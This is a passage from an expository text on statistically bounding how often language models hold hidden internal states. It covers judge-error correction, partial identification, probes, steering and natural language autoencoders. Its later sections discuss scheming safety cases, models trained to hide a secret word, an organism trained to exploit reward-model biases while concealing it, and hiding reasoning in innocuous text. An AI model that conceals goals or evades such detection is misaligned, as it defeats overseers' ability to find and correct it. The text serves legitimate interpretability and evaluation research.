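The formula is equivalent to $q - p^* = (Se+Sp-1)(p-p^*)$. For any imperfect proxy that does better than chance, the factor $Se+Sp-1$ lies between 0 and 1, so the reported rate falls between the true rate and $p^*$. An investigator who knows the sensitivity and specificity can therefore find the direction of the error without knowing $p$. With this proxy, a reported rate above 11.1 per cent is too low and one below it is too high, though chance variation can reverse this in small samples.

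The same formula applies when one language model grades another's answers, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) considers a judge that accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and rejects 70 per cent of wrong ones. This judge overrates models whose true accuracy is below 75 per cent and underrates those above it. A model that is right half the time would score 60 per cent, and one that is right 90 per cent of the time would score 84, so the gap between them would shrink from 40 points to 24.

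### Correcting the reported rate

Solving the formula for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}.$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Rogan and Gladen (1978). For a reported rate of 6.1 per cent, it gives $(0.061-0.05)/0.55 = 0.02$, the true rate in the example. If $Se+Sp=1$, the proxy flags conversations with and without the state equally often, so the reported rate contains no information about $p$ and the formula divides by zero. When $Se+Sp$ is only slightly above 1, the formula magnifies any error in $q$.

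Investigators rarely know a proxy's sensitivity and specificity exactly. Suppose the spelling proxy's sensitivity is between 0.5 and 0.7 and its specificity is between 0.93 and 0.97. A reported rate of 32.5 per cent then corresponds to a true rate between 40.5 and 62.8 per cent. That range is wide, but it still shows that the proxy understates the rate. A reported rate of 6.1 per cent corresponds to a true rate between 0 and 6.6 per cent. A specificity of 0.939 would produce that reported rate from false alarms alone, so the inference might never occur.

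A specificity below 0.939 would make the corrected rate negative. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that such a result means the assumed sensitivity and specificity could not have produced the observed rate, whatever the true rate was. A negative rate is therefore a sign that the assumed values are wrong or were measured on cases unlike the ones at hand.

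Edwards and colleagues also describe a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3 per cent) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate validation study had found that the test detected 208 of 221 infected people and gave one false positive among 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimate to 2.4 per cent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. About four-fifths of the variance comes from estimating the test's specificity on only 32 people. An investigator who wants to measure a rare internal state therefore needs many examples in which the state is known to be absent, as well as examples in which it is present.

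### Recent corrections of language-model judges

Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. They treated the votes as the truth and had GPT-4.1-mini judge the same pairs. They estimated the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a random tenth of the comparisons and used these estimates to correct the judge's win rates on the rest. Over 100 random splits, the correction reduced the average bias for all six models. The 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true win rate at least 95 per cent of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

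Lee and colleagues examined seven judges on this benchmark, and none was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate vary less than a simple average of the human votes. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. For internal states, collecting more human labels is often not an alternative, because people reading the output can't see the state either.

Other researchers used the correction in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares human and AI reviews of scientific papers. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar, with a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 on 164 pairs with known labels. At that specificity, it would label 3.2 per cent of pairs similar even if none were, so the researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever the reported rate was below 3.2 per cent. The calculation assumes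 that GPT-5.4 was equally accurate on all 65,704 pairs.

The correction cannot recover cases from a proxy that flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with customer-transaction agents in which a judge reported no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23. With $q=0$, the corrected rate is zero or negative whatever the judge's specificity. The study had measured the judge's sensitivity as roughly 0.2. A judge that caught each defect independently with that probability would miss all 23 only about 0.6 per cent of the time, so the judge's sensitivity on that batch was probably lower. However, the 0.2 refers to types of defect, not individual turns in a conversation.

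Comparisons between models are even more fragile. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, using Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same sensitivity and specificity for both models put it 33.0 points behind (95 per cent interval 19.4 to 49.3). The judge was much better at grading Qwen, with $Se+Sp-1$ equal to 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Treating it as equally good on both introduced an error, which the correction then magnified.

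Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the confident mistake but gave an interval from −63.5 to +52.8 points. Fiedler got the right sign with prediction-powered inference, which takes the average of a model's known labels and adjusts it by how much the judge's scores differ between labelled and unlabelled answers. The method estimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points, but its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 did not contain the true difference.

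Fiedler reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), which also compares the two methods, found prediction-powered inference more precise. But Lee and colleagues show in simulations that prediction-powered inference becomes biased when the true rate differs between the labelled and unlabelled data, while the Rogan–Gladen correction does not, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. An investigator has to decide whether the true rate or the judge's error rates are more likely to stay constant between the two datasets.

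The same problem could arise when comparing how often two versions of a model have some internal state. Suppose the state occurs in half of the conversations with each version, but the proxy's sensitivity falls from 0.6 to 0.3 because the newer version shows the state less. The reported rate then drops from 32.5 to 17.5 per cent, so the state appears to have become much rarer. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends correcting a judge's results only when the calibration examples cover the cases of interest, and otherwise reporting a set of possible values. Its protocol has not yet been tested on real agents with live judges.

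### Reporting a range of possible values

Economists have developed a general method for this called partial identification. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, applies it to quantities that are only set identifiable, like the price of the coffee in the café. The data and assumptions narrow such a quantity to a set of possible values, which he calls the identification region. Better data or stronger assumptions can shrink this region. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes starting with what the data alone allow, then adding assumptions to see what each one contributes.

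The spelling proxy shows how much depends on the assumptions. The table below ignores sampling error.

| Assumption about the proxy | True rate if 6.1% is reported | True rate if 32.5% is reported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 0–100% |
| Specificity at least 0.95 | 1.2–100% | 28.9–100% |
| Specificity exactly 1 | 6.1–100% | 32.5–100% |
| Specificity at least 0.95, sensitivity at least 0.5 | 1.2–12.2% | 28.9–65.0% |
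| Specificity 0.95, sensitivity 0.6 | 2.0% | 50.0% |

Assuming a high specificity raises the lower end of the range but leaves the upper end at 100 per cent, because the proxy might miss most of the true cases. The upper end falls only when the investigator also assumes a minimum sensitivity. Assuming a specificity of at least 0.95, instead of perfect specificity, reduces the lower end only slightly when the reported rate is high, but by about four-fifths when the rate is 6.1 per cent.

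Manski sums up the trade-off in his Law of Decreasing Credibility, which holds that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible. The exact figures in the last row are more useful than the ranges above them, but an investigator has less reason to believe them. Many researchers still prefer a single number. Manski mentions the statistician William Cochran, who helped propose a worst-case treatment of missing survey answers in 1954 but later played it down because the possible errors came out too large to be useful. Manski answers that if credible assumptions give a wide range, researchers should accept that they can't draw a stronger conclusion. He also points out that people who disagree about the stronger assumptions can often agree on the wide range.

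Several proxies still need calibration. If raters make errors independently, statisticians can estimate each rater's error rates from the pattern of agreement, without knowing any true answers. But language models with similar training may make the same mistakes and so agree on a wrong answer. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) shows that without the independence assumption, the raters' answers only determine a range for the true rate, and it relies on outside calibration to narrow that range. For example, three judges who all look for British spelling will all miss that a model inferred the user was British if the model wrote "color".

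### Monotonicity assumptions

Sometimes an investigator doesn't know how large an error is but has good reason to think it goes in one direction. Economists call this a monotonicity assumption.

Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, used one early in the pandemic. By 6 April 2020, Illinois had tested about 0.5 per cent of its population, and 19.5 per cent of those tests were positive. Manski and Molinari assumed that there were no false positives and that between 10 and 40 per cent of the people with negative results had in fact caught the virus. The infection rate among tested people was then at most

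$$0.195 + 0.4\times 0.805 = 0.517.$$

Nobody had data on the other 99.5 per cent of the population. Without a further assumption, the state's infection rate could have been anywhere from 0.1 to 99.8 per cent. But Illinois mostly tested people who had symptoms or had been in contact with a confirmed case, so Manski and Molinari assumed that untested people were no more likely to have caught the virus than tested people. This made 51.7 per cent an upper bound for untested people, and therefore for the whole population.

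The assumption could fail if, for example, infected people avoided tests because of stigma, a possibility Stoye (2020) raises in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*. The upper bound would then return to 99.8 per cent, but the lower bound would stay at 0.1 per cent because it depends only on the people Illinois tested.

Stoye also objects to assuming that 10 to 40 per cent of negative results are wrong. Under that assumption, the upper bound would be 40 per cent even if every test were negative, so no data could show that infections were rare. Stoye instead assumes that the test detects 70 to 95 per cent of infections, a range that the medical literature of the time supported. For the Illinois figures, this lowers the upper bound to $0.195/0.7$, or 27.9 per cent. An investigator who assumes that a model has some hidden state in at least a tenth of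 the conversations the proxy doesn't flag likewise assumes part of the answer.

Researchers studying language models face a similar selection problem when they closely examine only the most suspicious-looking conversations. If these conversations are at least as likely as the rest to involve the state, the rate among them is an upper bound on the overall rate. That assumption is reasonable for a state that usually leaves visible traces, but it fails if the state is more likely in conversations that look ordinary.

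Knowing that an output is more likely when the state is present does not fix the direction of the error. In every row of the first table, the model is more likely to use British spelling if it has inferred that the user is British, yet the reported rate is too high in one row and too low in another. To treat the reported rate as a lower bound, the investigator must make the stronger assumption that the model never uses British spelling without the inference. An upper bound requires that the model always uses British spelling when it has made the inference.

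Some monotonicity conditions hold by logic alone. The number of people who have ever caught a virus cannot fall, so Manski and Molinari could carry forward the highest lower bound from earlier dates. A model's capability doesn't fall either while its weights are fixed. If one prompt leads it to solve 55 of 100 problems reliably, the lower bound stays at 55 even if it solves only 30 with a later prompt. The bound no longer holds if the developer trains the model further.

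### Detecting a state and ruling it out

The direction of a claim determines which bound can support it. To show that a model knows an emergency procedure well enough to be useful, an investigator needs a lower bound on its knowledge, so a proxy that understates the knowledge is safe. The same proxy is dangerous when she wants to show that a model does not know how to make a weapon, because that claim requires an upper bound.

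Outputs usually provide a lower bound on how often a state occurs. One verified case shows that the state occurs, but when it doesn't appear in the output, the model may simply not have displayed it. For example, counting the transcripts in which a model mentions that it is being tested gives, at best, a lower bound on how often it recognises a test. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) also models capability testing as a way to estimate a lower bound on what AI systems can do.

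Safety arguments often need an upper bound on a model's capabilities. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) discusses arguments that a model could not cause an unacceptable outcome even if it schemed, meaning that it covertly pursued goals its developers did not intend. Developers usually support such arguments by identifying the capabilities the harm would require and testing the model for them. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) objects that failing a test is not strong evidence of inability, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers got the model's best performance. This objection is stronger for a model acting on its own, which might use abilities the testers never found, than for misuse by people, which depends only on the capabilities people can draw out.

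An upper bound therefore has to come from something besides the outputs. One possibility is a measured minimum sensitivity. Since false alarms can only raise the reported rate, $q \ge Se\cdot p$, and so

$$p \le \frac{q}{Se_{\min}},$$

whatever the specificity. If a proxy flags none of 1,000 randomly chosen conversations, then $q$ is below about 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. A minimum sensitivity of 0.6 puts $p$ below 0.5 per cent, whereas a minimum of 0.05 puts it only below 6 per cent. With no minimum, a clean result places no limit on $p$ at all. The sensitivity is itself an estimate. If it came from 30 detections in 50 known cases, it could plausibly be as low as 0.45, which raises the first limit to about 0.7 per cent. The known cases must also resemble the unknown ones, which is hard to check if the investigator found them because they were easy to detect.

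A limit on what the model can compute without writing anything down could also provide an upper bound. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only so many successive steps before it produces a token. If a plan requires more steps than that, the model has to write some of the intermediate results into the text, so their absence would rule the plan out. This argument holds only if the model has no shortcut, such as a memorised solution, and can't hide the intermediate results in innocent-looking text. Both conditions are difficult to establish for realistic tasks.

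The remaining option is to assume the worst about whatever the investigator hasn't measured. Suppose she can determine the state reliably in 900 of 1,000 conversations and finds it in 9. The overall rate is then at least 0.9 per cent, and at most 10.9 per cent if the other 100 are all positive. This requires no assumption about why those 100 were hard to classify, and it may be enough if a rate of 11 per cent would be tolerable. With Illinois's testing rate, the upper bound would be close to 100 per cent. A developer in that position can still choose, for instance, safeguards that would work whether or not the model has the state. Manski recommends a related rule called minimax regret, under which the developer works out how much worse each option could turn out than the best choice would have been, and picks the option for which that largest shortfall is smallest.

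## Measuring the internal state from activations

An investigator who can read a model's activations can use them to check a bound estimated from its outputs. Suppose she has counted conversations with British spelling to get a lower bound on how often a model infers that its user is British, and then trains a probe to detect that inference. If the probe flags many conversations in which the model wrote "color", her count probably missed cases, which is consistent with a lower bound. If the probe doesn't detect the inference in many conversations with British spelling, her count may include false positives and may not be a lower bound. Neither result is conclusive, because the probe's sensitivity and specificity are also imperfect.

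### Training and testing a probe

The investigator starts with labeled examples, such as conversations marked by whether the user mentions growing up in Leeds. She then chooses the layer and token from which to take activations. The last token of the prompt is a common choice because the model computes the first word of its answer there. If she tries 40 layers and reports the best test score, that score will tend to be too high, so she should choose the layer without looking at the test data.

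The usual probe is linear. From an activation $h$, it computes

$$P(\text{state present}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},$$

and training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to give the known labels high probabilities. The investigator then tests the probe on new examples, which should differ from the training examples in more than a few words.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, a self-published study of two small open-weight models, Sood asked each model every question twice, once plainly and once with pressure towards one option, such as a sentence saying that most people chose (C). A trial counted as "swayed" if the pressure moved the model's answer to the suggested option. One dataset had 10,000 rows but only 32 distinct claims, because most rows repeated a claim with a different biography for the user. A random split would have put every claim in both the training and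 the test data, so the probe could have learned which claims the model tends to give way on. Sood instead kept all trials about a claim on the same side of the split, so the probe was tested only on claims it had not seen.

The investigator also needs baselines. A classifier given only the text shows how much the probe could gain from the wording of the prompt. In the example above, it would do very well just by detecting "Leeds". A classifier given only the logits shows whether the same thing could have been learned from token probabilities, without the activations. A probe trained on shuffled labels should score about 0.5, and a higher score suggests that information has leaked from the test data.

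Sood's scores for two kinds of pressure, measured by AUC, were:

| What the classifier receives | "Most people chose (C)" | A user's biography and stated preference |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer | 0.579 | 0.616 |
| One dimension of the activation | 0.765 | 0.490 |
| The activation | 0.859 | 0.683 |

The answer is an important baseline because "swayed" is defined in terms of it. For the first kind of pressure, the probe clearly beat this baseline, and in one model the question text alone scored only 0.614. This is fairly good evidence that the activations contain information about whether the pressure worked. For the second kind, the probe's lead was small. Sood reports no comparison with token probabilities, so the same information may have been available to someone with access to them.

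### How much of the score belongs to the probe

Because a probe learns from its training examples, it can succeed by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to measure this. Suppose the real task is to predict whether a word is a noun, a verb or something else. In the control task, the investigator gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps it fixed, so that "table" might always be 2 and "run" always 3. The model cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which label goes with which word. The measure of interest is

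$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

If a linear probe scores 97 per cent on the real task and 70 per cent on the control task, its selectivity is 27 points. A larger neural network might score 97 and 92, a selectivity of only 5 points, so its 97 per cent is much weaker evidence about the model. Control tasks are useful only when the same items appear in training and testing, because no probe can predict randomly assigned labels for new claims better than chance.

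Voita and Titov (2020) measure how much work a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations for 1,000 sentences, but only Alice has the labels, each of which is "true" or "false". She could send Bob the labels at a cost of 1 bit each. Alternatively, she could send a first batch, after which both of them train the same probe on it and use its predictions to compress the next batch. With $K$ possible labels and batches ending at examples $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_m$, the total cost is

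$$L = t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\log_2 p_i(\text{labels } t_i+1 \text{ to } t_{i+1}\mid\text{activations}),$$

where $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. If the probe gives every correct label a probability of 0.9 after 100 examples, the remaining 900 labels cost 0.152 bits each, and the total is about 237 bits. A probe that guesses until it has 500 examples and then does equally well costs 576 bits. Both have the same final accuracy, but the first needed far fewer examples to find the property.

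Xu and colleagues (2020) give a formula for usable information, also called V-information. They fix a family $\mathcal V$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes, and define

$$I_{\mathcal V}(A\to S)=H_{\mathcal V}(S)-H_{\mathcal V}(S\mid A),\qquad H_{\mathcal V}(S\mid A)=\min_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\left[-\log_2 f(S\mid A)\right].$$

The first term is the uncertainty that remains when the best allowed predictor is not given the activations, and the second is the uncertainty that remains when it is. In the earlier example of two switches, $S$ is whether exactly one is on. If all four combinations are equally likely, a linear probe on the two entries can do no better than always predicting a probability of 0.5, so the usable information is 0 bits. For a small neural network it is 1 bit. An investigator who reports usable information therefore has to say which probes she allowed.

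Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compress blocks of activations into a small set of discrete codes and measure the mutual information between the codes for different parts of the computation. This requires no supervised probe. Compression cannot add information, so apart from sampling error the result is a lower bound on the mutual information between the activations themselves. The absolute values depend on how many codes are allowed, so they use them only for comparisons. In their experiments, models kept information about correct continuations that they did not write.

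### Why a probe errs in both directions

A weak probe misses information that is present. The two switches are one example. Another is a probe on the wrong layer or token, such as one that reads a vector before attention has added information from the relevant word.

A powerful probe can compute something that the model did not. For example, if a prompt contains the numbers 17 and 25 and the activations encode both, a large enough probe could learn to add them and output 42 when the model had not done the addition. Even a linear probe can find information that is present in the activations but has no effect on the model's answer, as the bracket experiments suggest for nesting depth.

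A probe's success on new examples, judged against suitable baselines, supports a lower bound on how much information the activations contain, but it doesn't show how much of that information the model uses.

### Steering and patching

To test whether a model uses some information, researchers can steer it by adding a vector $v$ to an activation:

$$h\;\to\;h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert},$$

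where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change relative to the activation. The vector might be the $w$ from a probe, or the difference between the average activations for two kinds of prompt.

In activation patching, researchers copy an activation from one run into another. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". They run the second prompt but replace one activation with the matching one from the first. If $m$ is the logit margin of "Paris" over "Rome", the effect is

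$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{Colosseum}}}{m_{\text{Eiffel}}-m_{\text{Colosseum}}}.$$

If the margin is 4 for the Eiffel prompt, −4 for the Colosseum prompt and 2 after patching, the effect is 0.75. The patched activation therefore carries enough information about the landmark to move the margin three-quarters of the way from its Colosseum value to its Eiffel value.

These tests need controls too, because almost any disturbance can change an uncertain answer. In one experiment on competition maths, researchers steered Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, away from what looked like a mistake in its reasoning. This corrected 11 of 65 answers, but steering with a vector made for a different problem corrected 10. Comparing the results only with the unsteered model would have made the vectors look much more specific to each problem than they were.

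Even when a well-controlled experiment succeeds, it shows only that the model responds to the added vector, which may be larger than anything that occurs when the model reads ordinary text. If removing the information makes the answer worse, that is better evidence that the model was relying on it.

A null result has more possible explanations. The model may not use the information, or it may use it at another layer, spread it across several tokens, or hold a second copy that the researchers didn't touch. If two copies are each sufficient, removing either one alone changes nothing, and researchers who test them one at a time would wrongly conclude that the model needs neither. For the same reason, patching a single place can understate how much a model relies on the information.

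### Reading activations without choosing a question

A probe can detect only the properties it was trained on labels for. Other methods show what an activation contains without labels. The logit lens takes the vector from a middle layer and applies the model's final step to it, skipping the remaining layers, to get token probabilities. For "New Orleans is in", "Louisiana" might become the most probable token some layers before the end. The method works because each layer adds to the vector, so a middle layer's vector is often already partly in the form the final step uses. Tuned versions first apply a learned transformation that brings the vector closer to that form.

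Sparse autoencoders describe an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary:

$$h\approx b+\sum_i f_i d_i,\qquad \text{with most } f_i=0.$$

Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many dictionary entries at once. A researcher then works out what each entry $d_i$ represents, usually by reading the texts that produce the largest $f_i$. Both methods have a fixed vocabulary, one of tokens and the other of dictionary entries, so an idea with no entry can go unnoticed.

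### Natural language autoencoders

Activation verbalizers describe a model's activations in sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) presents a way to train verbalizers without labelled answers. The researchers work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt with a placeholder in it. The researchers replace the placeholder's vector with one activation $h$, usually from about two-thirds of the way through the model, and the verbalizer writes a few short paragraphs, $z$. The second model, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation. The two train together to reduce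 the average reconstruction loss,

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\left[\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert^2\right].$$

The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions of an activation, and training makes the descriptions that led to better reconstructions more likely.

Starting from plain copies did not work, because the verbalizer had never received an activation in place of a word and wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both models a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarised what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of each one. The researchers then trained the verbalizer to turn activations into these summaries and the reconstructor to turn the summaries back into activations.

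The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal L}{\mathbb E\left[\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2\right]},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. It was 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training. At 0.7, the squared error is 30 per cent of what one would get by always guessing the average. That figure comes from varied text, and performance on fine details can be much worse. In the maths experiment, when versions of a problem differed only in one price, the average activation was a better guess than the reconstructions of three released NLAs.

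To test whether the descriptions relate to what the model does, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally followed with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, the verbalizer's text already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited this text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then passed both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the outputs. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but it worked only about half the time and some of the lines were garbled.

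The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the vector might have just made that word more likely. In a second test, which avoided this problem, a system prompt rewarded even numbers, and the model gave them even though the user had asked for odd ones. The vector from changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description, with the numbers left unchanged, produced more odd answers than a random vector did. The researchers warn that the original behaviour was brittle and that they couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

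In the rhyme experiment, Opus 4.6's behaviour did not change when the team replaced the activation at the line break with the edited reconstruction instead of adding the difference. The same replacement consistently led Claude Haiku 3.5 to write "mouse", but that test used an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the model's planning. The failure in Opus 4.6 may therefore have more to do with the choice of layer than with whether the model plans its rhymes.

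### Confabulation

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were true more often than specific details, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. They could check only statements about the text, so it is unclear whether these patterns also hold for statements about the model's internal state.

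*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examines four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open-weight models. Another language model, given only the NLAs' descriptions, could pick the true continuation of a text out of ten candidates at least 96.6 per cent of the time. Yet the source text contradicted or failed to support over 75 per cent of the statements in the descriptions. When a text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave three other names. Anthropic's team had found that the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training, but Lek and colleagues found in three new training runs that it rose as reconstruction improved.

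The 75 per cent figure probably overstates how often the descriptions are wrong about the activation. If a model infers something the text doesn't state, an accurate description of that inference counts as unsupported. Finding such inferences is the main reason to use a verbalizer, so an investigator can't discard every unsupported statement.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction is the wrong test of accuracy. The reconstructor can produce the right activation from a false sentence, just as a cloakroom ticket can identify a coat without describing it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an example from Chalnev, who developed a similar method independently. His descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but linear probes classified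 the same activations better.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* supports this argument. The researchers trained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, but asked Claude to make the warm-start summaries false. Although 99.3 per cent of the finished NLA's statements were implausible, it explained 68 per cent of the variance, compared with 70 per cent for an NLA trained normally. The false summaries still usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have been most of what the reconstructor needed. An NLA whose warm-start summaries described only the end of the text explained 67 per cent.

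Training did remove some errors. In another run, every summary ended with a call to destroy Carthage, and this sentence disappeared within the first 12 per cent of the reinforcement stage. It was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. A false statement that varies with the activation can help the reconstructor, so training does not select against it.

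A true statement can also fail to reduce the loss. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and the verbalizer writes "horizontal". This halves the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the reconstructor's best guess doesn't change and the verbalizer gets no reward. Lek and colleagues propose Flow-NLA, in which the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation. If the noisy copy could have come from either "right" or "up", the word "horizontal" shows that it was "right". In their tests, this limited the growth of confabulation and kept most of the gain in useful information. Flow-NLA still rewards text for predicting the activation, so unsupported wording can remain.

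### Do verbalizers convey privileged information?

A description can also be accurate without revealing anything about the model's internals. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested two earlier methods, Patchscopes and LIT, on models with 8 billion parameters. Both methods feed activations into another model, which answers a question about them, such as what currency is used in a country named in the original text. The paper compared them with a baseline that received the text and the question but no activations. On Llama 3.1, the baseline averaged 64 per cent, the same as LIT and well above Patchscopes at 38. On another model tested, the baseline beat both. High scores on this benchmark therefore don't show that a verbalizer has extracted anything from the activations that could not be inferred from the text.

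Li and colleagues then built a test whose questions could not be answered from the text alone. They trained the target model on biographies of invented people with invented favourite foods, sports and so on, which the verbalizer had never encountered. The target model learned these facts, but both methods scored zero on every one. When they instead assigned real-world attributes to the wrong people, the verbalizer's answers matched the stereotypes suggested by the names more closely than what the target model had learned, which suggests that the verbalizer was answering from its own knowledge.

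The maths experiment raised the same doubt about NLAs. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B had to answer each problem immediately, and the researchers checked whether the verbalizer's text just before the answer revealed how the model had solved it. On the 123 easiest problems, the text before a correct answer usually contained a hint of a suitable method, but it resembled a line of reasoning in only 16 per cent of cases. The researchers also asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to invent descriptions from the problem statements alone. The best of ten invented descriptions led to reconstructions as good as those from the real description. The researchers could not rule out that the verbalizer was inferring the problem and the likely answer from the activation, then making up the steps in between.

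Defenders of NLAs reply that Li and colleagues tested question-answering methods, in which the question itself suggests what to say. An NLA receives only one activation and no question, and its output is too short to copy out a long text. Defenders can also point out that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed some readings independently. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the verbalizer's text mentioned Russian well before the answer and before any plausible cue in the prompt. This led the team to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

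The best evidence that NLA descriptions do more than copy the visible text comes from models that conceal a word. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses twelve models trained to hint at "moon", "ship" or "snow" without ever saying it. The NLAs were trained on the original models and had no access to the secret word, yet their descriptions stated it at 14 to 27 per cent of token positions. The word never appears in the text, so the NLAs could not have copied it, although they might have guessed it from the hints. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reduce this risk by subtracting the original model's activations and describing only the difference. They recovered the word for most of their models.

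These results show that NLAs can reveal information that is not in the text, but a particular statement in a description may still be a guess. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore assesses each statement separately instead of giving the whole description one score.

The absence of a state from an NLA description is also not reliable evidence that the model lacks that state. In Sood's study, a classifier could tell from the NLA descriptions which answer the model had chosen (AUC of at least 0.98), but not whether the "most people chose (C)" sentence had changed that answer (AUC 0.577). The linear probe scored 0.859 on the second task using the same activations. Adding a true sentence about the influence to a description improved the reconstruction no more than adding a false one, so training may never have rewarded the NLA for mentioning the influence. How often an NLA mentions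 a state, including recognition of a test, is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on how often the state occurs.

### Model organisms

To measure the error rate of any of these methods, researchers need cases in which they already know the state. Only in model organisms do they know it by construction, because they trained the state in. For example, they can train ten models to conceal a word and ten similar models without a secret, then estimate a method's sensitivity and specificity by counting how often it finds the word and how often it reports one that isn't there.

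The error rates depend on how many positions an investigator checks. If the descriptions contain the hidden word at 14 per cent of positions, checking 20 positions would find it about 95 per cent of the time, assuming the positions are independent. The real figure is probably lower because neighbouring positions are not independent. Each extra position also adds a chance of a false alarm.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a more elaborate organism, a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by the reward models that score answers during training, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. An AI agent then investigated the model with different sets of tools. With an NLA, it could identify the cause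 of the model's behavior without access to the training data. A sparse autoencoder did not reliably help, because it revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

Two details weaken this result. An NLA trained at a later layer mentioned specific habits but not reward models, so an investigator who had chosen that layer would have missed the cause. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the organism, so it had the Oxford study in its own weights and may have supplied some of the explanation from memory, which is Li and colleagues' objection. The hidden-word experiments are less open to this objection because their verbalizers came from models that had never learned the secret.

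Trained-in states may also differ from those that arise naturally. A few thousand documents on one subject may leave a stronger and more uniform trace than years of varied text would. The experiment with implanted facts gives some reason for concern, because its adversarial probe seems to have responded partly to the tone of the training documents. If implanted states are easier to find, the sensitivity measured on model organisms will be too high, and an upper bound calculated by dividing by it will be too low. The measured sensitivity could instead be too low, because developers train many model organisms to hide their state, and a model whose state arose naturally might not hide it.

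A model may also not learn exactly what researchers trained it to learn, as the mixed results for the inverse cube law of gravity showed. Researchers can check a model organism's behaviour before relying on it, build several organisms by different methods, and use the lowest sensitivity they find. That sensitivity still might not hold for a state that nobody trained into the model.

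## Correct answers as evidence of knowledge

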